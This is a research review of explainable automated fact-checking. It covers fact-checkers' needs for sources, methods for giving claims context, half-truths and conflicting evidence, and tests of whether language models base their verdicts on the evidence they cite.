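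When preparing training data, researchers often merge labels such as "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into "not enough information". But a fact-checker may have plenty of evidence on both sides of a mixed claim and need to explain how it fits together, whereas an unproven claim lacks evidence. A system that learns one label for both cannot use its verdict to decide which explanation to write.

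### Primary and secondary sources

Participants insisted on primary sources where they could get them. These are original records, such as court documents, datasets, videos of the event or statements from the person who made the claim. Secondary sources, such as news articles, Wikipedia and finished fact-checks, report or interpret those records. To check a migration figure, one Polish fact-checker goes to migration officials instead of a news report that quotes them. The Ukrainian journalist avoids citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation".

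Automated fact-checkers mostly rely on secondary sources because these are easier to search and process than primary evidence, which may be a recording, a photograph or a messy table. Many systems also judge each document separately, whereas professional fact-checkers compare sources with one another. Warren and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 31% of papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included a method for retrieving evidence.

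The windmill experiment, which members of the same Copenhagen team ran later, also relied on secondary sources, namely finished fact-checks. To check the meme from primary sources, a fact-checker would need the 2009 book for the missing lines and the original studies for the payback times. Relying on finished fact-checks is reasonable in an experiment about explanations, but it would not satisfy the people interviewed.

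The collections of claims that researchers use to train and test systems have a similar weakness. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) warns that most of them depend on the judgements of established fact-checking organisations, which may reflect political or cultural biases.

Primary sources are not always better, though. A ministry's press release is primary evidence of what the ministry says, but its figures may be wrong. Whether a source is primary also depends on the claim. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts say in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) that community notes most often cite X and Wikipedia, neither of which they count as a primary source. But a post on X is the primary source for what its author wrote there.

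Existing fact-checks are useful when an old falsehood returns, and many of the fact-checkers in that study thought AI was well suited to finding them. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) presents a tool that finds earlier fact-checks in many languages, summarises them and suggests a verdict with an explanation. Its developers could not arrange for professional fact-checkers to evaluate it, so it is unclear how well it would serve them. At a minimum, a tool like this should show users that its verdict is based on someone else's earlier verdict.

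Few systems explain their choice of sources. All ten in Kotonya and Toni's survey explained only the last step, from evidence to verdict. Five years later, *Attacks by Content* (2025) still identified key research gaps in explaining why a system retrieved one document and not another, and why it judged a source unreliable.

The system in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, by Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, comes closer to what the interviewees described. A language model turns each claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five that assume the claim is true and five that assume it is false. The system searches the web for each question, summarises up to ten pages, and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A classifier turns the answers into a verdict, and a language model writes an article explaining it. Journalists can inspect the questions, pages and summaries.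 The search excludes fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim, which partly meets the chronological criterion that no system met in 2020.

The researchers showed the process and some examples to 103 journalists, 93% of whom had experience of fact-checking. About 62% rated its trustworthiness as high or exceptional, 54% gave its overall transparency those ratings, and only 38% did so for the transparency of its source selection and validation. Some journalists asked in their comments for clear criteria for choosing sources and assessing bias, much as Warren's participants had. The journalists did not use the system to check claims of their own, so the ratings show that they approve of this kind of explanation but do not show whether it improves their work.

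### How far the interviews can be trusted

The ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed, three of them from Poland, cannot represent a profession with more than 400 projects in 111 countries. Some of the findings rest heavily on the Polish participants. For example, all three people cited as finding numerical scores unhelpful worked in Poland. Every interview was in English, which may have excluded people whose experience of AI tools in other languages is worse.

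The interviews also rely on what people say they do and want. The American journalist said that she would click through to every source, but she was not observed doing so under deadline. Much of the participants' experience was also with other kinds of tools. The confidence scores that puzzled them came largely from detectors of AI-generated images, audio and video. Few participants seem to have used a system that takes a written claim and returns a verdict, so what they want from one is partly a guess about what would help.

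In 2024, participants complained that ChatGPT gave wrong answers about Ukrainian public figures, and they found it more useful for summarising documents than for finding evidence. Today's agents are much better at searching, so fact-checkers may find errors less often, but they are still obliged to let readers repeat the check.

Other interview studies support the main complaints. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), also by Wolfe and Mitra, drew on interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations and found that lack of transparency was among their concerns. Cuartielles (2026) interviewed representatives of 20 organisations in southern Europe between May and July 2024 and found that they used AI mainly for gathering, monitoring and detection. This fits the relaxed attitude of Warren's participants to tools that find claims, though attitudes may have changed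 since the 2024 interviews.

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) provide the best later evidence in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*. Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations operate in 41 countries. Participants still had trouble tracing sources, dealing with the uncertainty of probabilistic outputs and getting reliable results across languages. They also reported fabricated sources and citations, so an explanation has to let fact-checkers confirm that a source exists before they consider whether it is primary or credible.

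Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reports from a German conference that fact-checkers still find percentages such as "60–70% AI-generated" difficult to communicate. Warren's participants had mostly struggled to understand such numbers themselves, so a better explanation would have to be clear to both the fact-checker and the reader of the finished article.

Some organisations in the study by Bozkurt and colleagues have built chatbots that check claims for the public. If no editor reads a chatbot's answer first, readers see sources that nobody at the organisation has checked.

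## What context does a claim need, and can a system supply it?

"He signed the bill there last week" obviously leaves unclear who signed, which bill, where and when. The windmill meme reads as a complete thought, so only someone who knew the original passage would notice that part of it is missing. Software is better at filling obvious gaps, because the missing information is often in the text around the claim.

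Several kinds of context can change what a claim means or whether it is true.

| Context | Example | What a checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is meant | "Georgia has banned the drug" | Whether Georgia is the country or the US state |
| Time | "Petrol has never been so expensive" | When someone first said it |
| Place | "Collecting rainwater is illegal" | Which country's or state's law applies |
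| Definition | "Child poverty has fallen" | Whether the poverty line is fixed or moves with average incomes |
| Basis of comparison | "Burglary is up 20%" | Which year the comparison starts from |
| Original wording | The windmill quotation | What Hughes wrote about good sites |
| Omitted facts | "The company paid no tax last year" | That the company made a loss |
| Origin of an image | A real photograph of empty shelves with the caption "Today" | That a snowstorm emptied the shelves years ago |

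Systems often receive some of this context with the claim. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), each claim in AVeriTeC comes with its speaker, publisher, publication date and location. Someone who sends a chatbot a cropped screenshot supplies none of these, so test scores may overstate how well a system will work on screenshots.

Quotations need a separate check. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues used to trace errors looks for words such as "said", "announced" or "according to" in a claim. If it finds one, it calls the model again to check whether the cited passages establish who spoke, what they said and when, and it can block the verdict if they don't. This could catch the meme's false attribution to Homer-Dixon. But if the quotation had been attributed to Hughes, it might well have passed, because Hughes did write those words in 2009. A system has to retrieve the lines around the quotation,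 as well as the matching sentence, to detect what was cut.

A detector that looks for editing or AI generation would find nothing wrong with the photograph of empty shelves, because only the caption is false. The checker has to find out where the photograph came from. A copy posted in 2018 proves that it is at least that old, but failing to find an earlier copy doesn't prove that it is new. Details in the scene can also help, as when Caulfield's agent used the games on a shop shelf to rule out a date. A good explanation would show the earlier copy, with its date and caption, beside the new post, because the label "false" alone could leave readers thinking that the photograph is fake.

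### Making a claim stand on its own

Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that people can understand it without its original context. It matters most for long texts, such as chatbot answers, which checkers usually split into claims and verify one at a time. Researchers have often asked people to judge whether a rewritten claim makes sense alone and keeps its original meaning.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that such judgements are subjective and don't show whether a claim is fit for checking. One of their example claims is that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The claim doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits, so a search would find the right evidence anyway. They propose that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict.

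Their main example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulation. From this, a system extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". The test has three steps:

1. A language model writes the fullest version of the claim that the source allows, here that Smith supported government regulations in that episode of the podcast. If there is nothing to add, the claim passes and the test ends.
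2. The system searches for evidence twice, once with the short claim and once with the full version.
3. A model decides whether each set of evidence supports its own version. If the short claim has support, the model also decides whether the same evidence supports the full version.

Suppose the first search finds Smith opposing AI regulation, and the second finds the podcast. The short claim is then rated unsupported and the full version supported, so the missing context changed the verdict.

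There are seven possible outcomes. The last column shows how often each occurred when Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, extracted the claims and the evidence came from Google.

| Short claim supported? | Full version supported? | Does the short claim's evidence support the full version? | Result | Share of Claimify's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to add | – | – | Pass | 16.3% |
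| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | 47.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fail | 7.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Pass | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | No | Fail | 6.5% |
| No | Yes | – | Fail | 5.0% |
| No | No | – | Pass | 10.8% |

A claim extracted from a sentence can be faulty even when evidence supports both the claim and the original sentence, because the evidence may concern different things. For example, a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies could become "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might then confirm the claim with a page about John Miller, who designs buildings. The verdict would be the same as for the original sentence, but anyone who read the explanation would see that it was about the wrong man.

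Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. With Google, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, against 78.2% to 78.4% for three other methods. With Bing, the gap was smaller, and Claimify's lead over the closest method was not statistically significant. Across all four methods and both search engines, the short and full versions received different verdicts for 17.2% to 19.6% of claims. About a third of these passed anyway, because the short claim's evidence also supported the full version and the second search had missed it. Search may also explain some of the other differences, since two wordings of the same query can return different pages.

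Claimify also handles ambiguity more carefully than the other methods. It drops a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning, even with the surrounding text. When it infers context, it puts the addition in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see which words the software added. Those words are the most likely to be wrong. Dropping ambiguous sentences is safer than guessing, though a professional fact-checker would probably rather see the sentence with a note saying what is unclear.

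### What the test misses

The test uses only context from the source text. Metropolitansky and Larson gave the model the question and the five sentences before the one it was checking. The windmill meme could pass at the first step because it doesn't mention good sites, so there would be no such context to add. This limit is reasonable when the aim is to extract claims from a chatbot's answer without distorting them, but a claim that passes may still omit the fact that matters most.

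The test also reduces every verdict to "supported" or "not supported", so a refuted claim counts the same as one for which the search found nothing. In the John Smith example, if the podcast isn't online, the full version has no support either. Both versions are then "not supported" and the short claim passes, even though the system has found evidence that appears to refute it and would probably call it false. Both versions were "not supported" for about a tenth of Claimify's claims, but we can't tell from the figures how many of those were like this example.

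A two-way verdict also hides smaller changes. If a definition changes a claim from "true" to "true but misleading", a fact-checker would write a different article, but the test would record no change. The test is still sound in principle, but it would work better with AVeriTeC's four verdicts and a version of the claim that included what a search had found outside the source.

### Splitting text without losing the qualifiers

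Claims lose context when a system breaks a text into pieces. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. Many systems would split this sentence into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information. One would be that France has a population of 64.5 million, and a source that counts the overseas departments would contradict it. Checking the sentence as a whole avoids this, but then one wrong detail makes the whole sentence wrong.

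TriQua stores the core of a claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches qualifiers to it. For a claim about France's population, the triple is France, "has population of", 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. Qualifiers can also record a cause, a sequence of events or the source of a statement. The search query includes all of them, and the model that checks the claim marks which part is wrong.

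A text's score is the share of its units that are supported, where each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit. The sentence about France has three units, so it would score two-thirds if only the year were wrong, whereas a method that judged the sentence as a whole would give it zero.

Partial credit suits a long biography with one wrong date, but it is too generous for many public claims. A minister who says that unemployment fell to 4% in November, when it did so in March, has made a false claim and shouldn't get half marks for the correct figure. TriQua is stricter when it has to return a verdict on a single claim, because one refuted part can make the whole claim "not supported". Marking the error is probably more useful to readers than giving a score, because it would show them that the figure is right and the month is wrong.

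Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human ratings of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.91 across five models, and TriQua had a lower average error than two rival methods with every model. Scoring each triple and its qualifiers as one unit instead of separately increased the error.

TriQua was less successful at making facts understandable on their own. On a set of long answers about varied subjects, one judging model rated 95.4% of its facts as self-contained, compared with 98.0% for VeriScore, which extracts whole sentences. VeriScore sometimes made facts self-contained by adding details that weren't in the source. The check covered pronouns, relative times and places, and comparative terms, and it didn't penalise ambiguities already in the original text. Like Metropolitansky and Larson's test, it therefore doesn't detect facts that the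 writer left out.

Liu and colleagues found that checking short claims whole worked better than splitting them. The benchmark they used supplied the evidence. With the larger of two models, checking claims whole had an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for the splitting method TriQua and 83.6% and 81.1% for two other splitting methods. With the smaller model, TriQua scored four points lower than checking claims whole. Splitting might still help when a system has to search for its own evidence, since a narrow query can find a more relevant page, but the experiment didn't test this.

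### Looking up names before checking

Some claims need background before anyone can tell whether they can be checked. "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" looks like a statement about two scientists to someone who doesn't know they are cartoon characters. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) contrast this example with a tweet from a nurse complaining that Lindsey Graham got a vaccine first. Graham is a US senator, so there may be a public record to check.

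ContextClaim finds the names in a claim and retrieves up to five Wikipedia extracts for each. It ranks the extracts mainly by how close they are in meaning to the claim, and gives less weight to how well the article's title matches the name. A language model condenses the best extracts into a summary of about 150 words. A classifier then takes the claim and the summary and labels the claim as checkable or not.

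Li and colleagues tested this on tweets about COVID-19 and sentences from political speeches and debates, using several models with and without training for the task. Summaries by GPT-4o improved accuracy in 13 of 20 comparisons, but the effects varied widely. One model, Mistral, gained 12 percentage points on the tweets after training and lost more than three on the political sentences. The system found names in 92% of the tweets but only 38% of the political sentences, so it often had nothing to look up for the latter. Understanding a politician's claim that "we cut it by half" requires the preceding sentences, which Wikipedia can't supply.

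Three annotators rated summaries for 40 of the tweets on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave GPT-4o's summaries 2.93 for relevance but only 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether the tweet was checkable. For the claim "Alaska made history this year", for example, the system added accurate facts about Alaska's geography but not what the state was supposed to have done, and the classifier wrongly labelled the claim checkable. With summaries, Llama 3 missed fewer checkable tweets (7 instead of 23) but accepted more uncheckable ones as checkable (86 instead of 71).

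The same kind of summary also made verdicts slightly more accurate, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.3% on 6,666 claims based on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had removed the claims labelled "not enough info", where background that merely sounds relevant could do the most harm.

Looking up names therefore helps mainly to identify who or what a claim is about. The only name in the windmill meme is Homer-Dixon's, and a summary of his career wouldn't include how long a turbine takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

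### Searching by theme

Another way to find background is to look at claims on the same subject. In *CARAG*, Vallayil, Nand and colleagues (2025) observe that most systems run the search for each claim in isolation. Their method adds the claim's theme to the search.

It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. CARAG works as follows:

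1. It takes the claim's theme, such as climate change, and keeps only the claims and evidence in the dataset that have the same theme label.
2. It groups these texts into clusters by their embeddings and finds the cluster that contains the claim.
3. From that cluster, it keeps the texts whose similarity to the claim is at least 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. These can include related claims, their evidence, and evidence that people have already attached to the claim itself.
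4. It averages the embeddings of the texts it has kept, leaving out the claim, to get a theme vector: T = (1/n) Σ eᵢ, where each eᵢ is the embedding of one text and n is the number of texts.
5. It combines the theme vector T with the claim's own vector C to make the search query: Q = αC + (1 − α)T.
6. It retrieves the six pieces of evidence closest to Q, and a language model uses them to write a verdict and a short explanation.

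The weight α sets the balance between the claim and the theme. At α = 1, the theme has no influence and the search is an ordinary one. Vallayil and colleagues used α = 0.5, which weights the two equally.

FactVer is a dataset of 589 claims about climate change, COVID-19 and electric vehicles, taken from news articles. Most claims have six pieces of evidence. Annotators labelled each claim true, false or "not enough info" and usually gave a reason. Each of the three annotation teams worked on different material, so the dataset can't show how often annotators would have agreed.

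For the main comparison, Vallayil and colleagues took ten claims from each theme and generated explanations with an ordinary search and with CARAG. They compressed the explanations' embeddings to two dimensions and measured how far each one was from the centre of its theme. With one compression method, CARAG reduced the average distance from 0.256 to 0.202, although it did slightly worse on climate claims. With another, the distance fell from 48.5 to 48.4.

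These results show only that CARAG's explanations stay closer to the subject, which is unsurprising because the theme is half of the search query. They don't show that the evidence was better or the verdicts more accurate. Vallayil and colleagues report no test with readers. They argue that standard measures such as accuracy miss an explanation's thematic depth, which may be true, but an explanation with thematic depth can still support the wrong verdict.

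Their own case study, for example, uses the claim "The public is unconcerned about a climate emergency", for which a human annotator found too little evidence either way. CARAG retrieved items about car manufacturing, imports, Korean objections to electric-vehicle tax rules, an emissions trading scheme, businesses under investigation, and a journey that would have meant missing Wales's first match. None of them measures public concern. The language model still refuted the claim, as it did when given evidence from the ordinary search or evidence chosen by annotators. Vallayil and colleagues praise CARAG's explanation for linking climate change to economics and government policy, but a reader would wrongly believe that the evidence had settled the question.

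A follow-up in Vallayil's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Explainable AI* (2025), removes the need for theme labels and for evidence already attached to the claim. This is an important improvement, because a new claim has neither. The thesis varies α for the claim that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere cause climate change:

| Weight on the claim (α) | Verdict | What the explanation discussed |
|---|---|---|
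| 1 | Not supported | Long COVID and the labour market |
| 0.75 | Not supported | Whether long COVID had put 1.6 million people out of work |
| 0.5 | Supported | An estimate that long COVID could put 1.6 million people out of work |
| 0.25 | Supported | Britain's decarbonisation and emissions trading schemes |

Vallayil presents this as evidence that a stronger theme brings explanations closer to the claim. But only the last explanation is about climate change, and it is weak because an emissions trading scheme is based on the premise that greenhouse gases warm the planet and isn't evidence for it. Changing a setting that most readers would never see also reversed the verdict. Llama 2, a 2023 model, wrote these explanations using its 7-billion-parameter version. A current model would be much less likely to address the wrong claim, but it would still need better evidence to check the actual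 claim.

Thematic similarity can help when a claim is short or ambiguous. If the related claims are about immigration, the theme would direct a search for "Miller" towards Stephen Miller rather than people who design buildings. It is less useful for finding the fact that determines the verdict, because the evidence for and against a claim usually has the same theme. Passages about windmills at good sites and at poor sites would have similar embeddings, and averaging them would blur the difference. Sometimes the decisive passage has a different theme, like the one placing a town in France in the example of Acme's founder.

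It would be more promising to search for anything that could overturn the verdict. For the windmill meme, that would mean finding out under what conditions a turbine does generate as much energy as was used to build it, and where the quotation first appeared.

### Local and global explanation

Vallayil and colleagues also present CARAG as a way to combine local explanations, which account for a single verdict, with global explanations, which describe how a system reasons across many claims. They observe that most explainable fact-checkers offer only local explanations. *Explainability of Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2023), an earlier review from the same research group, recommends balancing the two and suggests starting by explaining a set of representative verdicts.

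In the case study, however, they use "global" differently. They call an explanation local if it uses only the evidence annotators chose, and global if it draws on a wider range of material. A global explanation by this definition might place a claim about climate change in its economic setting, but it still explains only one verdict. Usmanova and colleagues found that a model did best on climate claims when it read no evidence. That finding is closer to a global explanation in the usual sense, because it helps users predict how the system will behave on the next claim.

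CARAG does offer a useful local explanation of its search. It can draw a graph of the related claims and evidence that went into the theme vector, so a user could see what had influenced the search. This would partly meet the needs of the fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed. The graph would be more helpful if it also showed why each of the six retrieved items was relevant to the claim. For the claim about public concern, that would have exposed the problem immediately.

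### Half-truths and conflicting evidence

A half-truth is partly true but leaves out something that would change its meaning. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example "Electronic gadgets mandatory for e-census in 2023", which omits that the government would provide the gadgets. Its system tries to detect half-truths and edit them into accurate statements. An edited claim is a short explanation because it shows readers exactly what was missing.

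The paper's definition requires the omission to be intentional. A fact-checker can seldom prove that, and someone who shares the windmill meme may not know that someone cut it. A system can more safely report that a fact is missing and that the omission changes the meaning, without guessing motives.

*SEPSIS* (2023) uses the reporter's questions of who, what, when, where and why to find omissions. For example, a headline about Hillary Clinton announcing a climate fund for women answers who, what and why, but not when or where. The questions work as a checklist for visible gaps, but they would also flag many harmless ones, since no headline answers every question. They also wouldn't reliably lead anyone to ask who pays for the gadgets.

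AVeriTeC's label for such cases, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers two situations that need different explanations. In one, good sources disagree, and the reader needs to know why. If two studies give different payback times, for example, the explanation should compare their methods. In the other, the sources may agree, but the speaker has picked out the convenient part. The explanation then has to restore the missing context, as with the windmill meme. A system that returns the label without specifying which situation applies leaves the reader to work it out.

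The 2025 AVeriTeC competition at least rewarded systems for finding the missing facts. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a correct verdict earned credit only if the system's evidence covered enough of the facts in the evidence people had collected. The systems still did very badly on this label.

Models do much better when they are given the evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models the annotated evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims with the conflicting label. A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, chose "supported" or "refuted" instead for 18.7% of the claims. Four other models, each working on its own, did so for between 21.3% and 48.0%. Xu had described the conflicting label in detail, given three examples of it and told the models not to pick a side. These figures aren't comparable with the competition scores, which also penalise a system for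 using the label where it doesn't belong, but they suggest that finding both sides of the evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

Some of the models seem to have detected the conflict in the evidence but still given a one-sided verdict. Xu separately prompted the models to judge whether the evidence pointed both ways. The two models for which this check was reliable answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims with conflicting evidence on which they had given a one-sided verdict, but for less than 12% of the claims on which they had rightly given one. A system could therefore run this check before it issues a verdict and show the reader both sides when the answer is yes.

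Picking a side isn't always wrong, however. One of the 150 claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many fact-checkers would also call the claim false and mention the exception in the article. Xu acknowledges that nobody has established how reliable AVeriTeC's conflicting label is. The annotators' overall agreement was substantial, but the dataset's creators didn't report it for each label, and Xu started an independent check but didn't finish it. In this case, a sentence such as "False for healthy people, but long use of N-95 masks may affect some patients with lung disease" would be better than either label.

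Fixed rules can stop a model from ignoring the evidence on one side of a claim. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues used to trace errors, if the model rates some passages as supporting a claim and others as refuting it, the program accepts only "conflicting evidence" as the verdict. This rule would suit the windmill meme, but it would be a mistake when one passage is an old estimate and the other a later correction, because the dates resolve the conflict.

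*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a different design, a "Tribunal" in which an Advocate quotes evidence for or against the claim and a Challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. An auditor judges each quotation without knowing which role proposed it or which side it was meant to support, and a program works out the verdict. The program returns "conflicting" only if quotations on both sides survive and nothing in the evidence resolves the disagreement.

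On 300 AVeriTeC claims, the Tribunal alone judged 153 to 164 correctly, depending on which models filled the roles, while a single small model judged 186 correctly. The Tribunal declined to decide on almost half the claims. Using its verdict in place of the small model's whenever it reached one raised the total to 195, but a majority vote over five runs of the small model got 196 at a similar cost. The Challenger therefore added no more than repetition did. However, it could use only the passages it received and could not search for a qualification they left out.

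## Do models use the evidence they are given?

A system can be given the right passages and still base its verdict on something else, as may have happened with the windmill meme. If the model relied on stored knowledge and the passages made no difference, an explanation that cites them wrongly implies that the model checked the claim against them.

A correct verdict can still mislead readers if the model relied on stored knowledge instead of the passage it cites. Readers will reasonably assume that a different passage could have changed the verdict and that the system can check very recent claims just as well, but neither is true here. The verdict also will not change when the source publishes a correction.

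Any fact-checking system needs some stored knowledge to interpret evidence. For example, one test claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence links him to a street gang from South Central Los Angeles. A model can use that evidence only if it knows that Los Angeles isn't in Cuba. Stored knowledge becomes a problem when a model already has an answer about Williams and would give it regardless of the evidence.

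### Verdicts from the claim alone

The Williams claim comes from FEVER, a large collection of claims that people wrote from sentences in Wikipedia. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a model on FEVER claims without any evidence. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, while always giving the same label would be correct 33.3% of the time. The model could guess many labels from the wording of the claims. People who had to invent false claims often added a negation, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims.

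The researchers then wrote new claims and evidence so that each claim appeared once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it. Three systems that were given the evidence had scored 81% to 86% on ordinary supported and refuted claims. On the new pairs they scored 56% to 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Those systems are now outdated, but current language models can also manage without evidence, by drawing on what they learned in training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. It tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion. Each model classified claims as supported or refuted, first from their wording alone and then with the evidence that annotators had attached to them.

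| Dataset | Accuracy from the claim alone | Accuracy with the evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER (claims that combine several Wikipedia articles) | 53–64% | 61–65% | 1–10 |
| FEVEROUS (claims based on Wikipedia text and tables) | 61–64% | 76–82% | 14–20 |
| ClimateFEVER (claims about climate change) | 72–83% | 79–85% | 1–8 |

The climate scores overstate what the models know. The recall figures imply that roughly seven in ten of the climate claims have the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have matched the weakest model. The larger models did better than that, but giving them evidence added little. Llama with 70 billion parameters went from 83% without evidence to 84% with it.

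The results on HOVER are odder, because the models had the evidence and still got more than a third of the claims wrong. The labels may be part of the reason. HOVER's "not supported" category covers both false claims and claims that lack evidence, and the models had to label both as refuted.

A small gain in accuracy from adding evidence doesn't prove that a model didn't use it. If the model can already produce the right verdict from its training, it will give the same verdict whether or not it uses the evidence. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to make the evidence harder to use, remove it, or change it.

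### Evidence in a long prompt

Bernardelle and colleagues also hid the evidence in filler text from Wikipedia's article on the llama. They tested each model on 44 arrangements, placing the evidence at eleven evenly spaced positions, from the beginning of the prompt to the end, in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The table gives the worst and best accuracy on FEVEROUS across the four lengths for three of the models.

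| Model | Claim alone | Evidence without filler | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |

Qwen2.5-7B was right 52% of the time when the evidence was in the middle of the longest prompt, ten percentage points worse than with no evidence. An explanation that quoted the evidence would still have looked sound.

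Bigger models coped much better, though not evenly. Accuracy generally fell as prompts grew, but both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Text about llamas is also an unusual distraction, since real search results are mostly about the claim's subject. A passage that nearly answers the question may be harder to ignore than an unrelated one.

None of the five models is close to the best available in late 2026, which can probably handle 16,000 tokens easily. The results matter more for small open models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Keeping the evidence short is a sensible precaution with these models, and the system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied does this by giving the model at most eight passages.

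Even then, the order of the passages may matter. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, two versions of the researchers' system gave the model almost exactly the same passages, in a different order for 31 claims, and scored 65% and 61%. But when the researchers repeated 293 requests exactly, 20 verdicts changed, so they don't treat a four-point gap as meaningful. A reader who repeats a check may get a different verdict that no explanation could account for.

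### Taking the evidence away

If a verdict depends on a passage, removing that passage should change the verdict. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted sentences or phrases from evidence that had led three models to the right verdict, then asked people whether what remained was still enough. In 1,000 cases all three models had treated the trimmed evidence as sufficient, but people judged it insufficient in 430 of them. This error was more common when sentences were missing (275 of 400 cases) than when phrases were (155 of 600).

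The type of phrase mattered too. The models detected a missing but necessary date 63% of the time, but a missing adverb only 21% of the time. One claim is that a man "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it. Such words often decide whether a claim is true or misleading, so it is worrying that the models usually failed to detect their absence. The three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, are tiny by today's standards. The researchers also chose the cases by whether the models agreed, so 43% isn't a general error rate.

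Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, ran a similar test on newer language models. The model gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The program deletes those sentences and runs the model again, then deletes whatever the model cites next, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" as soon as the evidence is gone.

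The score for the first deletion is 1 − a₁/a₀, where a₀ is the model's accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ is its accuracy after one round of deletion, both measured against the original labels. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 claims correctly with all the evidence, but gives the original label for only 60 after the sentences it cited are deleted. Its score is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. A model that depended entirely on those sentences would score 1.

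The models tended to keep giving firm verdicts round after round, even as the sentences they cited were removed. In one case, Llama 3 8B judged that the evidence supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and it cited the right sentence. After that sentence was removed, it gave the same verdict and cited another sentence that didn't support the claim. A reader who saw only the first answer couldn't have known that the verdict didn't depend on the cited sentence.

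Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence. That is plausible for claims as familiar as the one about Queen, but the test can overstate this reliance. FEVER's annotators marked only enough evidence to settle each claim, so a model may sometimes find another sentence that also settles it. Each round of deletion makes this less likely.

The researchers also found a partial remedy. They trained models on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct label, and once without the evidence and labeled "not enough information". On four datasets, these models relied more on the evidence than models trained the usual way.

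### Knowing when the evidence is not enough

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a claim can be true even when the available evidence doesn't settle it. The paper examines how test collections build their "not enough information" cases, because that determines what a model can learn from them. If the evidence for such a claim is about an unrelated subject, a model can label the case correctly just by detecting the mismatch.

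Results from Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that this makes a large difference. Their test included 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". With a small store of passages, the system got 49 of them right. The store held nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims, and the system made only one mistake on those. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it found plenty on every subject and got only 14 of the 65 right. Nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those verdicts may have been justified, since the annotators may have missed a relevant page, but probably not dozens.

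Models also make the opposite mistake. In the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" for 33 claims although it had complete evidence and the annotators had reached a firm verdict. In 15 of these cases, the model itself declined to give a verdict. For example, it would not refute the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film based on a passage calling it science fiction, which seems fair because a film can be both. It also did not divide one stated number by another to check a percentage, which was less reasonable.

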